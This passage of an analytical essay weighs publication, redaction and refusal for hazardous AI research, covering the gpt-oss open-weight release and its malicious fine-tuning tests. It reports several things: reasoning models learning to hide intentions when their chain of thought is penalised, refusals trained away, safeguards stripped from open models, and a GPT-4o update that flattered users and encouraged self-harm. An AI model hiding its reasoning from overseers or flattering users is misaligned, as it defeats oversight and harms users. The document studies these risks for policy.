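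Whether defenders benefit depends on the same two conditions and three more. The paper has to prompt someone to start work on a solution, an effective solution has to exist, and it has to be practical to deliver to the people who need it. Software vulnerabilities meet these conditions unusually well. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the same flaw themselves. For these reasons, coordinated disclosure works well for software.

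The same habit of disclosure can do damage in other fields. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys, and building owners would have had to change their locks one site at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine, so warning people how to make them loses much of its benefit. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is an extreme case, because it could help someone make a nuclear weapon but wouldn't help anyone build a bomb shelter.

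Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed their arguments for openness from computer security without checking whether the same conditions held in AI. AI automates things that people do, so its misuse often exploits a social habit rather than a software flaw. They cited criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch.

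Automated detection is the usual reply, but Shevlane and Dafoe had two doubts about it. First, an attacker can train a system to evade the detector. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news for research, found that articles which had already got past its detector were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many of them. Second, a detector that works in the laboratory may be impractical in use. Catching fake voices, for example, might mean monitoring telephone calls and flagging many real ones. Defenders might also learn little from the paper, because a large platform such as Facebook employs many AI researchers, who are more likely than most attackers to find the same result on their own.

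They tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. The argument is persuasive for fake text and speech, the main concerns in 2020, but weaker for AI as a whole, because by their own reasoning the result depends on what the attacker targets. When an AI system finds flaws in software, the remedy is often still a patch, so the balance may be close to that of ordinary computer security. A system that helps design pathogens would raise the same difficulties as the viruses.

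Their point about spreading a solution also depends on the kind of model. If the university group had found its method against a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the developer could change the model or block the attack, and every user would get the fix at once. But the group's six models are open-weight, and copies sit on machines the developers don't control. The developers can make their next models more robust, but attackers can keep using the copies already in circulation, which the developers can't repair.

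A paper that offers no fix can still help defenders, including the officials who write rules for open-weight models. An unnamed biosecurity expert, interviewed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for its *Anonymous answers*, found it surprisingly difficult on entering the field even to define the problem, and favoured limiting secrecy. This is one person's experience, but it points to a drawback of secrecy that reviewers can easily miss if they only list the patches and detectors a paper might lead to. People who have never heard of a hazard don't work on it, and they don't complain about what the review body withheld.

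### Counterfactual availability

How much of the harm and benefit a reviewer should attribute to publication depends on how soon others would have the information anyway, which is called its counterfactual availability. If attackers would have the university group's procedure within a month anyway, publishing it today adds a month of misuse, but publication could add years of misuse if the procedure depended on an insight that nobody else is close to.

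Reviewers need to estimate separately how much each part of a release would help an attacker, because many people can reproduce a model after reading the paper, but far fewer could have had the original idea. Reviewers also need to consider the full range of attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe object to the common argument that a hostile government could do the research itself. That may be true, but many other attackers have less talent and computing power, and publication could help them a great deal.

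Reviewers who consider only how much publication helps attackers, and not how much it helps defenders, will misjudge whether to publish. If the information will come out soon anyway, publishing it now does less harm but is also less useful. Suppose everybody gets the information six months early. Attackers and defenders can both start six months sooner, so the period in which attackers have a method and defenders have no countermeasure is just as long as before. Warning defenders first would shorten that period.

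People disagree about which future events should count when weighing the risk of publication. Shevlane and Dafoe include the chance that attackers will discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another, but not the chance that other researchers will publish it. They think a researcher should ask which decision the whole field ought to make. Otherwise, five groups with the same dangerous result could each publish because the others probably will, even though all five would have preferred that nobody did.

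This rule is sensible for a conference, or for a large company whose competitors watch what it does, because either can influence what others publish. It is less convincing for a small group that knows a rival's preprint will appear on Friday. Refusing to publish would then lose whatever safety value the group's own paper has and prevent almost no harm. The section on refusal covers the opposite problem, the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several groups publishes and so decides the matter for all of them.

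Shevlane and Dafoe would also disregard the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, discounts information that is already public. The statute seems right about a single public fact, since withholding it will not make it secret again. But a working method may need ten separate advances, and ten review bodies could each approve one of them as a minor addition. A reviewer can handle both cases by asking what an attacker could do with this paper that they could not do with everything else already public.

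### An illustrative model

The considerations so far fit into a small formula. It is a teaching device, and all of its numbers are invented.

**net value = vV − dH − c**

- *V* is the safety value of full publication.
- *v* is the share of that value which the chosen release keeps. It is 1 for full publication.
- *d* is the probability of harm that the release adds, after allowing for counterfactual availability.
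- *H* is the size of the harm.
- *c* is the cost of review, here the extra work of deciding what to cut and checking the result. It is 0 for full publication.

*V*, *H* and *c* need a common unit, such as expected deaths. *V* is then the number of deaths that defenders could prevent with the information, and *H* is the number of deaths in a catastrophe. Refusal scores 0 because the baseline is a world in which the paper never appears.

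In this model, a redacted paper adds no risk if attackers can't recover the removed material, and as much risk as full publication if they can. Its *d* is therefore the *d* for full publication multiplied by *r*, the chance that attackers reconstruct the material.

If V = 120, d = 0.001 and H = 100,000, full publication adds an expected harm of 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 and scores 120 − 100 = 20. If redaction keeps 70% of the safety value and carries a penalty of 5, it scores 0.7 × 120 − 100*r* − 5 = 79 − 100*r*, where *r* is the chance that attackers reconstruct the missing content. Redaction therefore beats full publication when *r* is below 0.59. It scores 49 when *r* is 0.3, which is clearly better than full publication, but only 9 when *r* is 0.7, which makes full publication the better choice.

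If the harm is twice as large, full publication scores 120 − 200 = −80, which is worse than refusal's score of 0. Redaction scores 79 − 200*r*, so it beats refusal only if *r* is below about 0.40. A redaction with a 50% chance of failure is therefore worse than refusal, although it was the best choice in the first case.

| Expected harm of full publication (dH) | Full publication scores | Redaction scores | Best choice |
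|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 79 − 40r | Full publication, whatever r is |
| 100 | 20 | 79 − 100r | Redaction if r is below 0.59, otherwise full publication |
| 120 | 0 | 79 − 120r | Redaction if r is below about 0.66, otherwise full publication and refusal tie |
| 200 | −80 | 79 − 200r | Redaction if r is below about 0.40, otherwise refusal |
| 1,000 | −880 | 79 − 1,000r | Redaction if r is below about 0.08, otherwise refusal |

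The chance of reconstruction at which redaction is still the best option is highest when full publication and refusal are about equally good. When the expected harm is small, redaction prevents too little harm to justify losing 30% of the safety value. When the expected harm is very large, even a small chance of reconstruction is too much. So a review body that redacts every worrying paper as a compromise will be wrong in both of these cases. A section below covers the evidence on how large *r* is in practice.

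Reviewers can also use the formula to compare possible cuts. Redaction beats full publication when the harm it avoids, (1 − r)dH, is greater than the safety value it loses plus its cost. With the original numbers and r = 0.3, redaction avoids 70 units of harm, so it is better than full publication if it loses less than 65 of the 120 units of safety value. Good cuts remove details that are hard to reconstruct and that defenders hardly need. For the university group, deleting the exact training settings may meet only the second condition. Developers may not need those settings, but an attacker with a few hundred dollars can run experiments to find good ones.

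Counterfactual availability affects both *V* and *d*. Suppose other groups are about to publish, so that 90% of the benefit and 90% of the risk would arrive anyway. *V* falls to 12 and the expected harm to 10. Full publication then scores 2, and redaction scores 3.4 − 10r, so redaction wins only if *r* is below 0.14. Very little is at stake, and redaction's drawbacks offset most of the harm it could prevent. But if defenders would have got 90% of the benefit anyway and attackers only half of their advantage, full publication scores 12 − 50 = −38. The decision therefore depends on who would have the information first, not only on whether it will come out soon.

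### What the model leaves out

Reviewers have to guess every number in the formula, and they will be worst at guessing *d*, the added probability of harm. In the first example, full publication scores 20 if *d* is 0.1% and −10 if it is 0.13%. No reviewer can tell those two probabilities apart. Over a wider range, the model becomes almost useless as a calculator. With H still at 100,000, full publication scores 110 if *d* is 0.01% and −880 if it is 1%. The RAND matrix gives these last two probabilities the same score. Using numbers instead of words shows how much the estimate of *d* matters, but reviewers still have to guess it.

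James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, told the National Academies workshop about the review of a report his company wrote with Microsoft on ways to evade the screening of DNA orders. The reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious had an outsized influence because the authors could keep removing material until everyone was satisfied. Nobody could check whether the fears were justified, since that would have meant making the suspect proteins and testing them as weapons. When Nick Sofroniew's company, EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of proteins, asked its reviewers to concentrate on concrete and immediate risks, they agreed fairly easily. This suggests that a clear question reduces disagreement, but it doesn't show that the answers were right. The instruction could have led all of the reviewers to overlook the same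 unfamiliar danger.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, doubt that experts can supply such probabilities at all. They were replying to a defender of the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", which analysts used to set priorities against terrorism. Attackers often know things that analysts don't know and therefore can't account for. Attackers who see an estimate can also make it wrong by striking where the defenders least expect them. Citing Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasts, Brown and Cox conclude that expert predictions of what adversaries will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. The forecasts Tetlock studied were not about publication, so the finding may not apply exactly. Still, it is a good reason to use the model for thresholds, because reviewers who can't estimate *r* may agree that it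 is well above 0.40.

Brown and Cox also showed that multiplying separate estimates can rank risks in the wrong order if the quantities are correlated. The illustrative model has this fault. Suppose reviewers think the paper is equally likely to interest only weak attackers or to interest capable ones. Capable attackers are more likely to succeed, do more damage when they succeed and are better at reconstruction, so these quantities are correlated.

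| | Weak attackers | Capable attackers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added probability of harm (d) | 0.02% | 0.18% | 0.1% |
| Harm (H) | 20,000 | 180,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of reconstruction (r) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm, full publication | 4 | 324 | 164 |
| Expected harm, redacted publication | 0.4 | 291.6 | 146 |

A reviewer who puts the three averages into the formula gets 20 for full publication and 29 for redaction, and chooses redaction. This understates the harm, because the quantities are correlated and multiplying their averages doesn't give the average of their product. The true expected harm of full publication is 164, so it scores −44. Redaction has a safety value of 79 and an expected harm of 146, so it scores −67. Refusal is better than both, and redaction is the worst option because it gives up safety value and mainly stops the least dangerous attackers. The example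 is deliberately extreme, but the correlation is plausible for any redaction that a skilled laboratory could undo.

Reviewers' mistakes can also be correlated. Averaging five independent guesses at *d* cancels some of the error, but five colleagues who trained in the same field and read the same papers may all be wrong in the same direction. If the same five review every paper, they will repeat the error each time.

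The model also assumes that a redacted paper does no harm if nobody can reconstruct the missing details, but readers still learn that something works, which is an idea hazard. In a 1999 email, al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly expressed concern that they were simple to produce. A reviewer can allow for this by attributing some of the harm to the claim alone. If the claim accounts for 20% of the harm, redaction in the first example scores 59 − 80r, and *r* must be below about 0.49 for redaction to beat full publication. With the harm doubled, *r* must be below about 0.24 for redaction to beat refusal. Redacting the methods section does not help when the claim is the main hazard.

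The formula covers misuse but omits some other effects of publication. For example, a paper can intensify a race between developers, which is why Wasil and colleagues included that effect in their questionnaire. The formula also treats a 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths as equal to 100 certain deaths. Many people would accept a worse average outcome to avoid the risk of catastrophe, and a review body that agrees with them should give large harms extra weight.

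Finally, the model treats refusal as permanent, although a review body can still publish later. Suppose the expected harm of 100 reflects an even chance of 0 or 200, and a few months of tests would show which. Publishing now still scores 20. If the review body waits, it will publish in the harmless case and score 120, or refuse in the harmful case and score 0, for an average of 60. Delay reduces the safety value because defenders lose time, but in this example waiting beats immediate full publication as long as less than two-thirds of that value is lost.

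## Publishing in full

The safety value of full publication, *V* in the illustrative model, depends on what readers do with the paper. If nobody changes a system or a rule because of it, *V* is zero. Readers can reduce risk in several ways, which require different parts of a release.

| How readers reduce risk | The least they need | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Other laboratories adopt a fix | Method description | Training details and code, if the fix works only with certain settings |
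| Outsiders find errors | Results and a detailed method | Data and code; weights, if the error is in how the model behaves |
| Other groups repeat the work | Method and training details | Data and code |
| Governments learn of a danger | The claim and the results | Weights, so that officials can run their own tests |
| Defenders use the model itself | Weights | Instructions for running it |

### How openness reduces risk

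Some fixes are easy to pass on. OpenAI found that a reasoning model can learn to hide its intentions if training penalises "bad thoughts" in its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company therefore put no direct training pressure on the chains of thought of these two open-weight models. Another developer could copy that practice from a one-sentence description. But if somebody invented a form of safety training that withstood the university group's procedure, other developers would probably need the training details too.

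Outsiders can sometimes find errors without a publication. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the nonprofit, which works on biological risks, used private access to test an OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. With the separate biology filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which then supplied a version that refused them all. Publication adds readers whom the company did not choose and who don't need permission to report what they find.

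Missing training details do the most damage to replication. Several groups have found that filtering hazardous material out of the training data greatly reduces a model's knowledge of biological risks, but OpenAI saw little effect from its filtering of gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the filtering method may matter. A precise comparison isn't possible because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed or how much computing power it used for filtering. Those two figures would hardly help an attacker, so a review body that cuts all training details by habit would hinder safety research with almost no security benefit.

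A government needs less information than someone replicating the work does. A claim and a headline result are enough to alert it, and with the weights it can check the claim itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for open-weight protein models. Developers have sometimes cited data filtering as a reason to release weights openly. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering worked but that its effects did not necessarily survive further training.

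Although open weights let officials learn more about what a model can do, they also make it harder to see how people use it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could detect and ban accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. Nobody can monitor a model running on a stranger's computer in this way.

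Defenders can also use published models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff tried to reverse-engineer the attack. The safeguards on advanced closed models blocked this work as if it were an attack, so the staff used open-weight models to help with the investigation. More than 70 companies made a similar argument in a July 2026 letter, quoted by CBS News, that asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Some signatories sell AI products or chips and have commercial reasons to want open models. The Hugging Face case is better evidence, although the makers of the closed models could also have solved the problem by giving known defenders a version with fewer restrictions.

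### What researchers said must be shared

In 2019 machine-learning researchers felt much more strongly about publishing methods than about publishing models. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers who had papers accepted at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

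Each respondent rated how openly researchers should share three parts of a research project, chosen at random from seven. The scale had six points, from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". The top point was chosen by 84% of respondents for a high-level description of the methods, but by only 22% for the trained model. Respondents thought that researchers should almost always share their results and a detailed description of the methods, and that sharing code and training data should be encouraged but not required. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

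These answers somewhat support redaction, since most respondents would have let authors withhold the model. They support cutting training details less strongly, because those details are often part of the detailed description respondents wanted to see.

The survey also asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work with some chance of adverse impact. Fifty-nine percent agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. Zhang and colleagues defined this as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing. Someone could support such discussions and still oppose ever withholding a paper, so the figure doesn't show that most researchers would accept a refusal to publish. The following year, NeurIPS went further and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting advisers.

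The figures are now mainly of historical interest, chiefly because respondents answered before anyone could download a model that scores close to experts on questions about biological threats. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and their publications were cited less. Each respondent rated three items, so at most about 225 people rated a typical item.

### The gpt-oss release

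OpenAI published the weights of its language model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, along with a smaller version. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. OpenAI released the weights in full, which matter most to an attacker who can't afford to train a model, but it described the training data only in outline, so this was not full publication in the strict sense.

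Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, thought this missed the point, because a determined attacker will change the model first. The team, which worked at OpenAI, therefore attacked gpt-oss-120b before the company released it:

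1. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.
2. They gave the model further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero and general ability held up.
3. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, using specialist questions and a web browser. They trained another on 264 hacking puzzles.
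4. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

OpenAI chose o3 because it had already judged that model to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, in creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
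|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below | Level, within noise |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | Roughly level | Level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

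SecureBio ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. The fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. No version of gpt-oss beat o3, and none of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field even after this training. The company also judged that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It then published the model's weights but withheld the maliciously trained versions. Wallace and colleagues described their training only at a high level, so the paper supporting this open release was itself redacted.

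### Criticisms of the tests

This was a much better test than counting refusals, but o3 is an awkward model to compare against. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the method for OpenAI, noted that o3 was itself close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, all except the test on published protocols. A model that scores a little below o3 may therefore have only a small margin of safety.

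Nobody outside OpenAI can say how small, because the company has not published the score a model needs to count as High. METR asked for clear criteria, and asked again after reading the published paper. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share or explain them.

OpenAI's claim that other open models were at or near the same level is true of most of the tests in the table, but gpt-oss is clearly ahead on the unpublished protocols, which experts wrote down from their own laboratory work. That test is arguably the most informative of the four, since no model could have found the answers online.

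Other errors push the results in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But they also acknowledged using fairly small datasets and simple tools, and not retraining the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. The tests are therefore more reassuring about gpt-oss's lead over its rivals than about its distance from the High threshold.

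The outside review led OpenAI to make changes, but its scope was limited. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether to release the model. It acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, including 9 of the 12 they had marked urgent. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, but said its conclusions did not change.

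Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their approach, so their paper is a small test of whether publishing a safety method leads others to adopt it. So far there is little sign that it has. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices they propose, and most met none. Nothing obliged developers to spend money on the published method.

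### Irreversibility

If OpenAI's conclusion was wrong, the company can't correct the mistake by withdrawing the model. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model. OpenAI went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. According to CFG's *can open weight models ever be safe*, hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since the release.

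A test before release also measures the model with the tools available that year. Most of the improvement in the biology version came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. The browser isn't part of the weights, so attackers can replace it with something better at any time. Better training data or cheaper computing would also help them. METR pointed out that a biology start-up could heavily retrain the model for its own purposes and then publish the retrained version, a possibility OpenAI had left out of scope.

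A published model won't necessarily become more capable later. When Wallace and colleagues let the biology model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, its scores did not rise. None of their additional methods for improving the cybersecurity model's scores added more than four percentage points. These results make it less likely that simple tricks will suddenly make a model much more capable, but they can't rule out methods that nobody had invented in 2025.

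An irreversible release doesn't lead straight to an attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from the open-weight models it tested. But she calls getting information out of a model "one small step", because an attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release a biological agent. Governments can obstruct those later steps, for example by requiring companies to screen orders for DNA. A review body should count only defences that already exist, because it can't recall the weights while it waits for others.

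One response is to release in stages. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes open-weight models, assesses both a model and how ready defenders are for its misuse, then chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. Releasing in stages gives defenders time and may reveal problems early, but the last stage is as irreversible as an immediate release.

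### Marginal risk

The main reply to the argument from irreversibility applies counterfactual availability to a whole model by considering its *marginal risk*. This is how much a release changes the risk compared with some baseline, usually the models and other tools that people can already get. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an open model adds almost no net risk when it only repeats capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. It recommends the most intensive testing for models that are more capable than the best closed models, and lighter measures for those well below that level.

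This reply is strong when the new model is equivalent to an existing one. The older model's weights can't be recalled either, and better tools will improve both models, so the new release adds little even in the long run. But equal test scores don't establish equivalence. Wallace and colleagues note that models may also differ in how easily people can run or fine-tune them, and in how often they make things up. If a model matches other models' scores but needs less hardware, more attackers can run it.

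Marginal risk also depends on the choice of baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for using inconsistent baselines, including human performance and competitors' models. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. During the tests, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI relied on both in concluding that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field. These releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss without changing its capabilities. If Casper and colleagues are right that only OpenAI had reported malicious fine-tuning before release, the models OpenAI relied on had not passed a comparable published test.

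This reasoning can justify almost any level of danger if developers repeat it often enough. Suppose that the best open model scores 50 on some test, that a score of 65 indicates serious danger, and that developers consider anything within 3 points of the best existing model a marginal addition. After five releases, each scoring 3 points higher than the last, an open model scores 65, and every developer can truthfully claim to have added very little. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. Open models have improved since then, and Guerra's team found the ones it tested quite comparable to frontier models.

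A review body can avoid this trap by setting an absolute limit before it looks at what competitors have released, and refusing to publish any model above that limit. OpenAI's High threshold was such a limit, but as long as the scores behind it are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the company would keep to it after a competitor published a model that exceeded it.

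## Refusing or delaying publication

A review body that refuses to publish can still change its mind, which it can't do after a release. But it loses some or all of the benefits of openness described above, depending on how long the refusal lasts and whether anyone outside hears about the result in the meantime.

### Forms of refusal

| Form | When it ends | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
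| Permanent refusal | Never, unless someone reopens the case | Secrecy about the claim as well as the method | Defenders learn nothing |
| Embargo with a date | On a day the review body sets in advance | Most of the safety value, but later | The date may arrive before any defence does |
| Delay until a defence exists | When defenders can counter the method | A head start for defenders | The defence may never come |
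| Private disclosure | No set end | The warning to people who can act on it | Any recipient can leak it |

The university group could use any of these forms for its manuscript. Permanent refusal is the best way to keep attackers from learning that the procedure works, provided the group also keeps the refusal secret. It suits a result that nobody else is close to finding and whose main danger is the claim itself. MIRI's policy of nondisclosure by default came close to permanent refusal for most of its results.

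An embargo forces someone to review the decision again, but on its own it protects nobody, because it delays attackers and defenders equally. The group should therefore also disclose the research privately to the developers of the six models, so that they can prepare during the embargo.

If the group delays publication until a defence exists, it would also have to tell someone who could build that defence. It would need a condition for publishing that can be met. New open-weight models might one day withstand the procedure, but the copies of the six models already in circulation never will, so the group could wait forever for the procedure to become harmless.

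People also reverse refusals for reasons unrelated to any defence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

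### The unilateralist's curse

Rotblat had assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When several groups have the same result, it stays unpublished only as long as all of them refuse to publish it. Each group estimates the value of publishing, and some estimates are too high. One high enough estimate leads to publication, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*, modelled on the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

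Suppose that several groups have found the university group's procedure, and that publishing it in full would score −80, as in the illustrative model when the expected harm was 200. Each group estimates the score independently, with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 80, and publishes if its estimate is above zero.

1. A group wrongly publishes only if its error is above +80, which is one standard deviation. The chance of that is 16%, so the chance that it refuses is 84%.
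2. Two groups both refuse with a chance of 0.84 × 0.84, or 71%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore 29%.
3. For *N* groups, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84^N.

| Groups with the result | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this example is selfish, and the groups' estimates are right on average. In general, the chance that at least one of *N* groups publishes is **P = 1 − F(−S)^N**, where *S* is the true score and *F(x)* is the chance that a group's error is no greater than *x*. For a much worse paper, with a true score of −160, the chance that at least one of five groups publishes falls to 11%. That figure is probably too low, because a given mistake in the estimated probability of harm changes the score more when the harm is larger.

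The calculation also assumes that the groups err independently. If all five made exactly the same mistake, they would behave like one group, and the chance would drop back to 16%. Real groups probably fall between these two cases.

### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which anyone in this position reduces their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the bias. The obvious first step is for the groups to compare their evidence and reasoning, but they may not know about one another, and sharing details of a dangerous procedure also spreads it. They may still disagree after hearing everything.

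A group that can't talk to the others can require a higher estimated value before it publishes. It asks what it should believe if it is the only one in favour of publishing. In that case every other group has reached a lower estimate, so its own is probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a case in which the true values of initiatives average zero and vary as widely as the errors in the groups' estimates. The threshold rises from zero for a single group to 0.54 standard deviations for two groups and 1 for four.

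In the example, four groups would then publish only if their estimates were above 80. The chance that the harmful paper comes out falls from 50% to 9%, while a paper that really scores +80 still comes out 94% of the time. The precaution rarely blocks such a paper, but each group has to guess how many others have the result, which is hard when all of them are keeping quiet.

The groups can also agree to let someone else decide. If five groups voted and obeyed the majority, the harmful paper would be published only 3% of the time. A large group of American microbiologists came close to this in 1974, when they halted research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The halt lasted until attendees at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. If nobody can organise a vote, each group can imagine one and publish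 only if it thinks most of the others would agree.

It isn't obvious who should vote. A laboratory that judged this kind of research too dangerous to begin has nothing to publish, so a vote among those who hold the result leaves out some of the most cautious people. Deferring to an institution can also recreate the problem at a higher level. A company's internal committee restrains its rashest researcher, but the most permissive company then decides for the industry. National laws restrain companies but leave the decision to the most permissive country.

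A rule that gives many people a veto, like Conjecture's, has the opposite fault of blocking papers that should be published. If any one of five reviewers could block a paper with a true score of +80, there is again a 58% chance that at least one would. A majority vote reduces the risk of both errors.

The best objection to conformity comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most people with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear that universal conformity would have improved the past. But they answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess independence helped. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*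 builds its reply on their concession.

Neither side has a systematic count of cases, but the examples suggest that deferring to colleagues who oppose publication is easier to defend when the material contains instructions for causing harm than when it warns of a danger. Ellsberg revealed what a government knew about its own war, and gave nobody a new means of mass killing. If the university group's colleagues all wanted to hide even the fact that the safeguards fail, it would be much less dangerous for a dissenter to tell the six developers than to post the code.

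### Google DeepMind's embargo

A company can delay a paper for reasons that have little to do with preventing catastrophe. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the report was based on seven current and former DeepMind scientists' accounts. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers", the Google work behind today's language models.

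Google did not publish some papers at all. These included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, its main family of models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company also held back work that showed its own models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

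These scientists gave competition as the reason. A commercial embargo looks the same as a safety embargo from outside, but nobody has to be preparing a defence during a commercial one. The reported refusals are harder to excuse than the delays. A paper about weaknesses in a widely used model may be hazardous, but it is also a warning, and a review body concerned with safety would at least have sent it to the model's developer.

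Companies that tighten their publication rules may also lose staff. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Zeki, which tracked moves between laboratories, think DeepMind's rules may have weakened one of its main attractions. The timing of the departures is consistent with this. But a quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, which also withholds some of its research, so freedom to publish is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

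### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In its best-known refusal of 2026, OpenAI withheld a model because of the model's own behaviour. The company had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and to Codex, its programming tool, in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

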